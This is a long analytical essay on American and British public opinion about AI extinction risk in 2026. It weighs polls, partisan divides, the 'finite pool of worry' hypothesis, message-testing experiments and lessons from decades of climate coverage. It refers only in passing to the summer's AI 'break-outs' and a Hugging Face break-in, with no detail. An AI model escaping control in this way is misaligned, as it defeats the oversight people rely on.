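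The strength of the answers is also hard to interpret. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, which is far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Some of them must believe this, but others probably picked the strongest option to show alarm. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in an earlier survey for the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%.

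Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times, and few pollsters have published such a series. The best one on extinction is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is larger than sampling error would explain, since the margin of error on the change would be about eight points even with only 300 liberals in each survey. The one-point fall among conservatives is well within sampling error.

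However, two readings three years apart don't show when in that period the rise happened. YouGov's liberals could have become worried gradually from 2023 on, or quickly in the summer of 2026. Napolitan's polls show how much opinion can move between two similar readings. Its pollsters asked American voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for the country. "Good" led by one point in June 2023, by 20 points in July 2025 and by one point again in December 2025. Most of the July lead disappeared within five months, well before the September warnings.

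Quinnipiac's polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison for the September coverage. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. These figures had barely changed since the poll Quinnipiac published on 30 March, even though the six months in between included the break-outs, Coxon's thread and constant television coverage. The March release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good.

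That is evidence against a large general turn against AI in September, but it doesn't show whether people became more afraid of extinction, since someone might expect AI to be useful every day until it becomes catastrophic. Quinnipiac's 73% would be the right figure to track, but its September release includes no earlier result for that question.

Other repeated questions also make it hard to tell whether the warnings changed opinion. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reported that 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI before September. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October and found that more of them were worried about the speed of AI development than before. The warnings could explain this rise, but Pew also found sharp rises in the shares who expect AI to harm the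 environment and schools, which Coxon and Hubinger had not warned about. These rises suggest that people had other reasons to become more negative during 2026.

The polls show that worry about AI was high in September and October, but they don't show that the coverage raised it. To show that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, used the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026, so it could measure how much opinion drifts without such coverage. A third round in the autumn would have made a useful comparison.

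These surveys appear to weaken the explanation that people came to fear AI through using chatbots rather than through news coverage. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The researchers could not tell whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more likely to use it, but neither would make growing use a good explanation for growing fear.

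### The partisan gap on AI

YouGov also found that conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity in 2023, but that liberals were 17 points ahead by September 2026. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain why only one group's views changed.

A likely explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and wants to develop AI faster than China. His stance could have held conservatives' worry down while news coverage pushed it up, leaving it flat overall. The data are equally consistent with conservatives having ignored the coverage. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because its leading companies and the president seemed to be on the same side.

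The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The gap was larger in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans seem nearly as willing as Democrats to agree that there is some danger, but less willing to call it very serious or to say that AI is developing too fast.

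Neither party has become the clear choice of people who worry about AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. A slightly larger share of independents (64%) than of Democrats (61%) viewed AI unfavourably. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, respondents answered "about the same" more often for AI regulation than for any other policy, with 22% of both Democrats and Republicans giving that answer. The parties are much further apart on climate change, and have been for decades.

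### Trust in AI companies and support for slowing down

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity was the bigger concern, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The leading AI companies' warnings mostly cover both risks, but headlines in September were about autonomous agents.

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% did not trust them at all, another 29% did not trust them much, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a theory many columnists supported. These results are compatible, because a person can believe that Dario Amodei is sincerely frightened of what he is building and for that reason not trust him to build it.

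Support for slowing AI is broad, but the level measured depends on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, which offered two, 48% said that AI is good enough and companies should pause development, and 31% said that development should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac's poll from the same month offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who would rather slow down will evidently choose a pause if the only alternative is full speed.

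Regulation is even more popular. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9% against. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. But none of these pollsters asked people to choose between controlling AI and, for example, cheaper housing, so respondents could call a policy important without giving anything up. Lawmakers can learn from these polls how many people agree with a policy, but little about how many would change their vote over it.

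### Whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can worry about only so much at once, so growing concern about one danger reduces concern about others. If so, growing alarm about AI could weaken concern about climate change. The hypothesis resembles the distraction hypothesis but applies to worries of any kind.

The psychologist Elke Weber brought the idea into climate research in 2006. One of her examples was a study of farmers in the Argentine Pampas, who became less worried about politics as they became more worried about the climate, although political risks had not diminished. Evidence from the financial crisis also seemed to fit. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less often for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

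But a search is a sign of attention, and people can stop looking up a danger and still fear it. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to separate attention from fear, because a new danger reached nearly everyone within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. Surveying the same people twice is a much stronger test than comparing two separate samples, because a difference between the samples can't be mistaken for a change in people's views.

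In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others published a broader test, using surveys from several countries as well as news and social media. Worry about COVID did not reduce worry about climate change, and people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. The pandemic did, however, crowd climate change out of news and conversation. They concluded that the evidence supported a finite pool of attention better than a finite pool of worry. The finding is more persuasive because Weber had done much to popularise the idea of a finite pool of worry.

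Nobody has published a comparable test for AI, but Chapman's surveys allow a rough one. In them, fear of AI replacing workers and fear of climate change rose together and then fell together, whereas the displacement hypothesis predicts that fear of climate change falls when fear of AI rises. Between 2024 and 2025, fear of AI replacing workers rose by 2.4 points, fear of climate change by 1.1 and fear of its local effects by 3.1. In 2026, fear of AI replacing workers fell by at least 1.9 points and fear of climate change by at least 1.5.

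These changes are small, and different people answered each year. The 2.4 points should be treated with particular caution because Chapman University's own comparison, *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), gives no change for the AI item. The 2026 fall in climate fear coincided with the new AI questions, but a general decline in fear is a simpler explanation than displacement by AI. Fears of illness, bereavement and economic collapse fell by much more, and AI is unlikely to have displaced those too. The total amount of fear is evidently not fixed, since Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings* (2024) describes Americans becoming more afraid of nearly everything between 2015 and 2018.

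There is no good evidence that worry about AI has displaced worry about climate change, and some weak evidence that it hasn't. AI could still take news coverage and parliamentary time away from climate change, because both are limited. This competition may affect legislation more than any change in how much people worry.

For many people the two worries also overlap, because the data centres that run AI use large amounts of electricity and water. In September 2025 AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute surveyed 3,154 Americans for AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). They found that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29% each for cryptocurrency and meat production and 23% for air travel. The International Energy Agency estimates that aircraft emitted several times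 as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as all the world's data centres, so carbon dioxide alone doesn't justify more concern about AI than about air travel. But people may also be thinking of water, local noise, their electricity bills or how fast AI is growing.

This worry continued to grow in 2026. Chapman's respondents ranked AI hurting the environment about nineteenth among their fears, and Pew found in October that young adults were driving the rise in negative views of AI's environmental effect. News coverage is unlikely to have caused the worry, at least before late 2024, because until then environmental damage appeared in fewer than 2% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues collected. People who oppose a data centre near their home may have learned about it without reading the news. Some of them will describe their concern to a pollster as worry about AI, and others will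 describe the same concern as worry about the climate.

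## Experiments on what alarming messages do to people

The polls of autumn 2026 could not show whether the September warnings made people more afraid, because the summer's break-outs and the arguments over data centres could also have affected respondents' answers. Comparing people who had read about Jacob Coxon with people who hadn't would not help much, since those who follow AI news may already have been more worried.

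Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who reads an alarming message. With enough participants, readers and non-readers will be nearly identical on average in age, politics, chatbot use and even traits nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the message is almost certainly the cause.

Few researchers have run experiments on how alarming messages about AI affect people. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% (about 31) used survey experiments.

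### What critics mean by distraction

In June 2023, within weeks of the *Statement on AI Risk*, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected several versions of the argument that talk of AI extinction distracts from present problems. Nature's editors thought that such talk lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate and encourages nations to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted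 people to concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad added that political leaders can use distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

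Swoboda and colleagues object that nobody has shown talk of extinction caused these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and probably for much of the fear too. They add that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. Their co-author Uuk is hardly neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The objection is still fair, but the lack of evidence doesn't rule out distraction from present harms.

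Most of these claims are about companies and governments. A simpler claim, often made alongside them, is that readers have limited attention, so someone alarmed about extinction will care less about biased hiring software. Researchers can test this claim with a survey.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from the online panel Prolific, in samples balanced by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

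One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about AI's present harms, another read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated what AI was likely to cause or capable of causing, a question the researchers later decided mixed up two things. In May participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they answered all three questions.

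They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which stopped them from choosing convenient ones afterwards. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about three false positives, so they corrected their p-values for the number of tests. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. Asterisks mark changes that were still statistically significant after the correction.

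| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
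| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem modestly more plausible, raising ratings by 0.28 points, or 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not fall. In February they rose slightly, perhaps because people who read that AI is dangerous in one way begin to suspect that it is dangerous in others. In June, when people rated everything on the same scales, they considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

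The May result for impact is the only sign that alarm about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. People who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the significance threshold and too close to ignore. But the June study was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely among Americans. Half of the May participants were British, and Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test in Britain, so an effect there remains possible.

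Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy, and thought neither had happened.

Hoes's own statement was more cautious than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. Her caution is justified, because reading five headlines once is very different from following months of coverage. Repeated warnings might preoccupy people with extinction in a way that a few minutes of reading cannot, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

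Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, because rating one highly didn't require them to rate another lower. Editors have limited space on the front page and committees have limited time for hearings, so both have to leave something out. Newsrooms and parliaments could therefore neglect present harms even if readers remained just as concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulatory attention.

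The experiments also show little about behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their first study, but they used ratings to test for distraction. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effects could come from reading any bad news about AI rather than news about extinction in particular.

### Whether present harms lost attention or money

After the spring of 2023, the Ford Foundation increased its annual funding for two of the best-known groups working on AI's present harms. If warnings of extinction drew resources away from such work, these groups should have found it harder to raise money. In August 2023 the foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 for five years. Its support for Gebru's Distributed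 AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the harms AI does now.

Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 show no general loss of interest in AI's present harms either. After adjusting for interest in AI as a whole, searches about extinction risk had little clear relationship with searches for most present harms or for the people who campaign on them. But when extinction searches rose by one standard deviation, copyright searches fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount.

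All of this evidence is weak, because ChatGPT raised interest in many AI topics at once, foundations take months to decide on grants, and nobody knows how much these groups would have received if no one had mentioned extinction. The evidence is also mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said this was because existing international bodies were already working on bias and disinformation. But journalists kept covering present harms. In the 27-country sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, articles on legal and rights problems outnumbered those on existential risk by more than four to one.

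Experiments on officials would be more convincing, but there are few of them. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as much as expert information did. None of the emails was about extinction, and no published experiment appears to have tested extinction warnings on legislators.

The closest experiment, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: a summary of fears about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that discussed AI without mentioning existential risk. Giving the comparison group a text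 improved on Hoes and Gilardi's design, because every participant had just read about technology. But only 111 experts took part in the survey, fewer than 30 for each text, so only a very large difference would have been detectable.

### Which harms move people to act

A message can worry people without making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In October 2025, each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

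Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test only ranks messages, so someone who found all 18 persuasive still had to reject some. Without a control group, the result can't show that extinction messages fail to move people, only that people find them less compelling than messages about jobs. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist who made its patient doubt reality did for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so even the top-ranked theme may not lead to much political action.

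Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They advise campaigns to start with everyday harms, which gives them a stake in this result. But they also want governments to prevent catastrophe, so they aren't trying to cast doubt on the danger.

They explain the result partly by terror management theory, which holds that people push away reminders of their own death, but admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. They also give a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved many viewers, which they explain by saying that viewers could still remember the Second World War. But if people shut out reminders of death, the film should have failed to move them anyway, so the familiarity of a threat seems to matter more than whether it reminds people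 of death.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, got a similar result from a preregistered randomised trial. In March 2026 it had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The lab planned the experiments to help AI safety campaigners choose their messages, according to its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk*.

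Random assignment makes this better evidence than the American ranking, but the index is easy to misread. If the most effective harm scores 100 by definition, the gap between 100 and 14 could reflect a difference of only a few percentage points in how many people sign. Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs came first among Americans and well behind the environment among Britons.

*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a real-life comparison. About 300 people joined a London march by the campaign group PauseAI in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching.

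Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives reacted to messages about AI. The most persuasive argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups can't establish cause, but the finding is consistent with the February result in which fear of catastrophe and concern about present harms rose together.

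### Why before-and-after studies are weaker

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, surveyed 350 Americans in April 2023. Each group of 50 read or watched one of seven news items about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions before and after. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% of people became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

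Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this the news items caused. People who have just read about AI and extinction will naturally mention AI when asked again what could wipe out humanity. They may also guess what the researchers hope to hear. A group that read about asteroids would probably have become more worried about asteroids, which would have shown how large these effects are. The rises in concern were two to five times as large as the 0.31 points that Hoes and Gilardi measured on a similar scale with a control group. Full articles may be more persuasive than headlines, and the questions differed, so the lack of a control group may not explain the whole gap.

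The Existential Risk Observatory also concluded that trusted outlets were more effective, because The Economist's article did best and two Fox News items did worst. But only 50 people saw each item, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and the items differed in many ways besides the outlet. Its comparison over time is more useful. Before seeing any news item, 12.3% of participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction, up from 6.9% of the people it surveyed in December 2022. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys, so the rise could reflect either the news coverage or ChatGPT itself.

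The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a larger effect. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after it, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, but they had also attended an event with Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book under discussion and the survey report.

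For *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk. Concern rose after every story, which could again be partly an effect of asking twice. Each story had two versions, and the one about an individual victim raised concern significantly more than the one with statistics. Asking twice can't explain that difference, because both groups answered twice. Writers who warn of extinction are at a disadvantage here because they have no actual victim to describe.

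### What frightening climate messages do

The largest climate experiment suggests that fear affects easy actions differently from those that take more effort. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention used facts about the damage from climate change to provoke negative emotions. Others had people write a letter to someone in a future generation or think about how climate change would affect their own region.

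The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and tree planting. To get trees planted, participants did the tedious job of searching through lists of numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%. The largest increases in beliefs and policy support were much smaller, at 2.3% and 2.6%, and came from other interventions. No intervention made people plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, made them plant fewer. Fear may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, or the reading and writing may have left some participants more tired than the control group when they reached the tree-planting task. Other interventions also reduced planting, which makes it harder to blame fear in particular.

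A million shares are therefore poor evidence that a post will lead people to do anything difficult. This applies to Coxon's thread, whose best-documented effect is its reach.

Alarming messages can be more effective when they tell people what to do. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton (not Geoffrey Hinton) and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran a randomised trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* reports that, when asked beforehand, people said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent messages that told them what to do, with pictures of floods, got more engagement. That is a reason for caution about studies like Trippenbach and colleagues', which depend on people knowing what would move them. Engaging with a Facebook post, though, takes much less commitment than going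 to a protest.

British campaigners have also shown a film about the climate and nature crisis at local meetings, usually followed by a discussion. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that the share of attendees who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%. Among people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours, though people who stay that long are probably more motivated to begin with.

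CAST also found that each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher weekly odds that its member of Parliament (MP) would sign the campaign's declaration, so five screenings were associated with roughly double the odds. The screenings were not assigned at random, and places with many screenings probably also have many activists who write to their MP. Still, this is a rare attempt to measure whether an alarming message reaches lawmakers.

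### When fear leads to action

Health psychologists have studied fear for decades, mostly in campaigns about things like smoking. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) is the best-known account of why frightening messages only sometimes work. In this model, people who meet a warning first judge how severe the danger is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether anything would reduce it and whether they could do it themselves. If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting the person who raised it. A smoking warning that shows a diseased lung should therefore work better if it includes a helpline number.

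Psychologists disagree about how fear affects people who aren't told what they can do about a threat. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that fear appeals generally worked, worked better with advice on what to do, and did not backfire. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) included only studies that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it. In that much smaller set, a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. Both reviews support giving people something effective to do. Neither settles the question for AI, because no individual can remove much of the danger from AI or climate change the way a smoker can by quitting.

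Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, tested a similar idea on a political cause. About 3,500 British adults read one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text. All five arguments improved attitudes, but only the one that showed protest working raised the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by two percentage points. Presenting protest as a basic right under threat made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did.

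By this standard, most AI warnings are badly designed for the public. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* names a danger but no response. The pause letter was directed to laboratories and governments, and Coxon's request to other researchers. Evan Hubinger's admission that nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for superintelligence could easily convince a reader that nothing will work. Witte's model predicts that many readers of such messages will accept that the danger is severe and then avoid thinking about it. Several of these warnings were never meant to mobilise the public, though. Hubinger was answering a colleague, and the 2023 statement was meant to let experts admit their fears.

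Climate campaigners can offer people small things to do, such as flying less or insulating a house, even if the effect on the climate is tiny, whereas nearly every useful response to AI risk is political. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests seven projects for people who can't work on AI safety full time. He argues that most people already want AI companies to be more careful, but that the issue isn't yet important enough to them. He concedes that each person's effect is modest, and his case depends on the pressure that millions could put on politicians together.

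Who delivers a message may also matter. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues ran four studies with about 55,000 people and found that Americans were most willing to act when both scientists and ordinary citizens backed a solution, according to Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026). Leaders in government and industry were less persuasive. Many AI warnings come from the heads of companies, but campaigners could also cite polls in which large majorities support safety standards.

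Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this would make an extinction warning more effective. A suitable experiment would give some people the warning alone, others the same warning with a specific request, and others the request alone, then count how many in each group had contacted a politician a month later. Social Change Lab's low score for extinction might mean that people find the danger unbelievable, or that they believe it but see nothing they can do, and campaigners would need to respond very differently in each case.

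## What decades of climate coverage did to opinion and law

Climate change has been in the news for almost four decades, far longer than any experiment on alarming messages has run, and long enough to compare what governments did while people were alarmed with what they did afterwards. Some major climate laws followed a peak in attention, but one peak led to almost no government action, and the largest American climate law passed after coverage had started to fall.

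### When attention peaked and when laws passed

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural variation. The New York Times put his testimony on its front page. Two months later George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Governments also founded the IPCC that year, but officials had begun planning it in 1987, so Hansen's testimony had little to do with it.

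| Period | News attention | Laws and treaties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988–1992 | Jumps after Hansen's testimony | UN climate convention, with no binding limits on emissions (1992) |
| 1997 | Well below later peaks | Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified |
| 2006–2008 | First great peak | US fuel-economy law (2007), British Climate Change Act (2008) |
| 2009–2010 | Another peak, around the Copenhagen summit | No binding treaty, and no vote in the US Senate on a cap on emissions |
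| 2015 | Lower than in 2009 | Paris Agreement |
| 2019–2021 | Highest peak, in 2021 | British net-zero target (2019), EU climate law (2021) |
| 2022 | Below the 2021 peak | US Inflation Reduction Act |
| 2025 | 38% below the 2021 peak | Congress repeals much of that act's support for clean energy |

Britain is the clearest case of a law following attention. The Climate Change Act set a binding target for 2050 and created an independent committee to advise on five-year limits and check progress. Only a handful of MPs voted against it, even though the bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed weeks earlier. Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs attribute its passage to competition between the parties. David Cameron had used the environment to change the Conservatives' image, and Labour did not want him to outdo it. By 2011 only 7% of Britons named the environment as a top issue, according to Jones's *Making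 people care about the climate* (2026), but the committee was still at work. Anthony Downs had predicted that institutions created while attention was high could survive into the last stage of his issue-attention cycle, after interest had faded.

Americans became alarmed at about the same time, but much less legislation followed. The share who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and was back to 28% by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. News coverage followed a similar pattern, peaking in 2007 and 2008 and then falling towards its 2002 level, as the sociologist Robert Brulle told PBS in an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). The House of Representatives passed a cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Public concern had already begun to wane in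 late 2007 and fallen sharply in 2008, just as Congress was debating comprehensive legislation, according to Brulle and Jenkins's *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012).

Buller (2026) recalls in *Don't say climate change* that the climate movement grew in the years after the Paris Agreement and peaked in 2019, with the school strikes and the campaign for a Green New Deal. The treaty may have helped create that attention by giving campaigners a promise to hold governments to.

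News coverage of climate change was highest in 2021. That December Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, blocked their huge bill on climate and social spending. The following August, after private talks with him, the Senate passed a smaller bill by 51 to 50, with roughly $370 billion for energy and climate. Democrats named it the Inflation Reduction Act, after a problem voters were complaining about at the time. Much of it consisted of subsidies, which are easier to pass than taxes but also proved easy to repeal, and a Republican Congress ended many of them three years later.

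A climate law passed soon after a peak in attention is weak evidence that the attention caused it. If the peaks are 1988, 2007, 2009 and 2019–2021, and lawmakers get two more years after each to respond, these periods cover 13 of the 38 years from 1988 to 2025. About a third of all laws would therefore fall inside one even if attention had no effect. Passing laws also doesn't guarantee lower emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

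### What moved American concern

The best-known attempt to separate the causes is *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins. They asked why concern rose and fell between 2002 and 2010 when the science hardly changed. No pollster had asked the same question often enough, so they combined 74 surveys by six organisations, with 84,086 respondents in all, into a quarterly index of how many Americans saw climate change as a serious threat.

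The index stood between about 41 and 45 until 2005, rose to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and was below 45 again by the end of 2008, according to the Ohio State University release *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012). Brulle and colleagues checked which factors rose and fell with it. They measured signals from politicians by counting press statements, votes and hearings in Congress. They also counted news stories, scientific papers, extreme weather events and articles in campaigners' magazines, and allowed for unemployment, oil prices and war deaths.

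| Possible influence | Effect on concern, 2002–2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Statements and votes by politicians | Largest |
| State of the economy | Second largest |
| Amount of news coverage | Significant, but coverage mostly followed politicians, campaigners and the economy |
| Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) | Strong for about a year |
| Major scientific reports and popular science magazines | Slight |
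| Routine scientific papers | None |
| Extreme weather | None |

News coverage did affect concern about climate change, but on this account reporters were largely passing on what politicians and campaigners had said, so coverage was not an independent cause. Craig Jenkins concluded that scientists were wrong to expect people to learn about the threat and then demand action, saying "It is a political battle".

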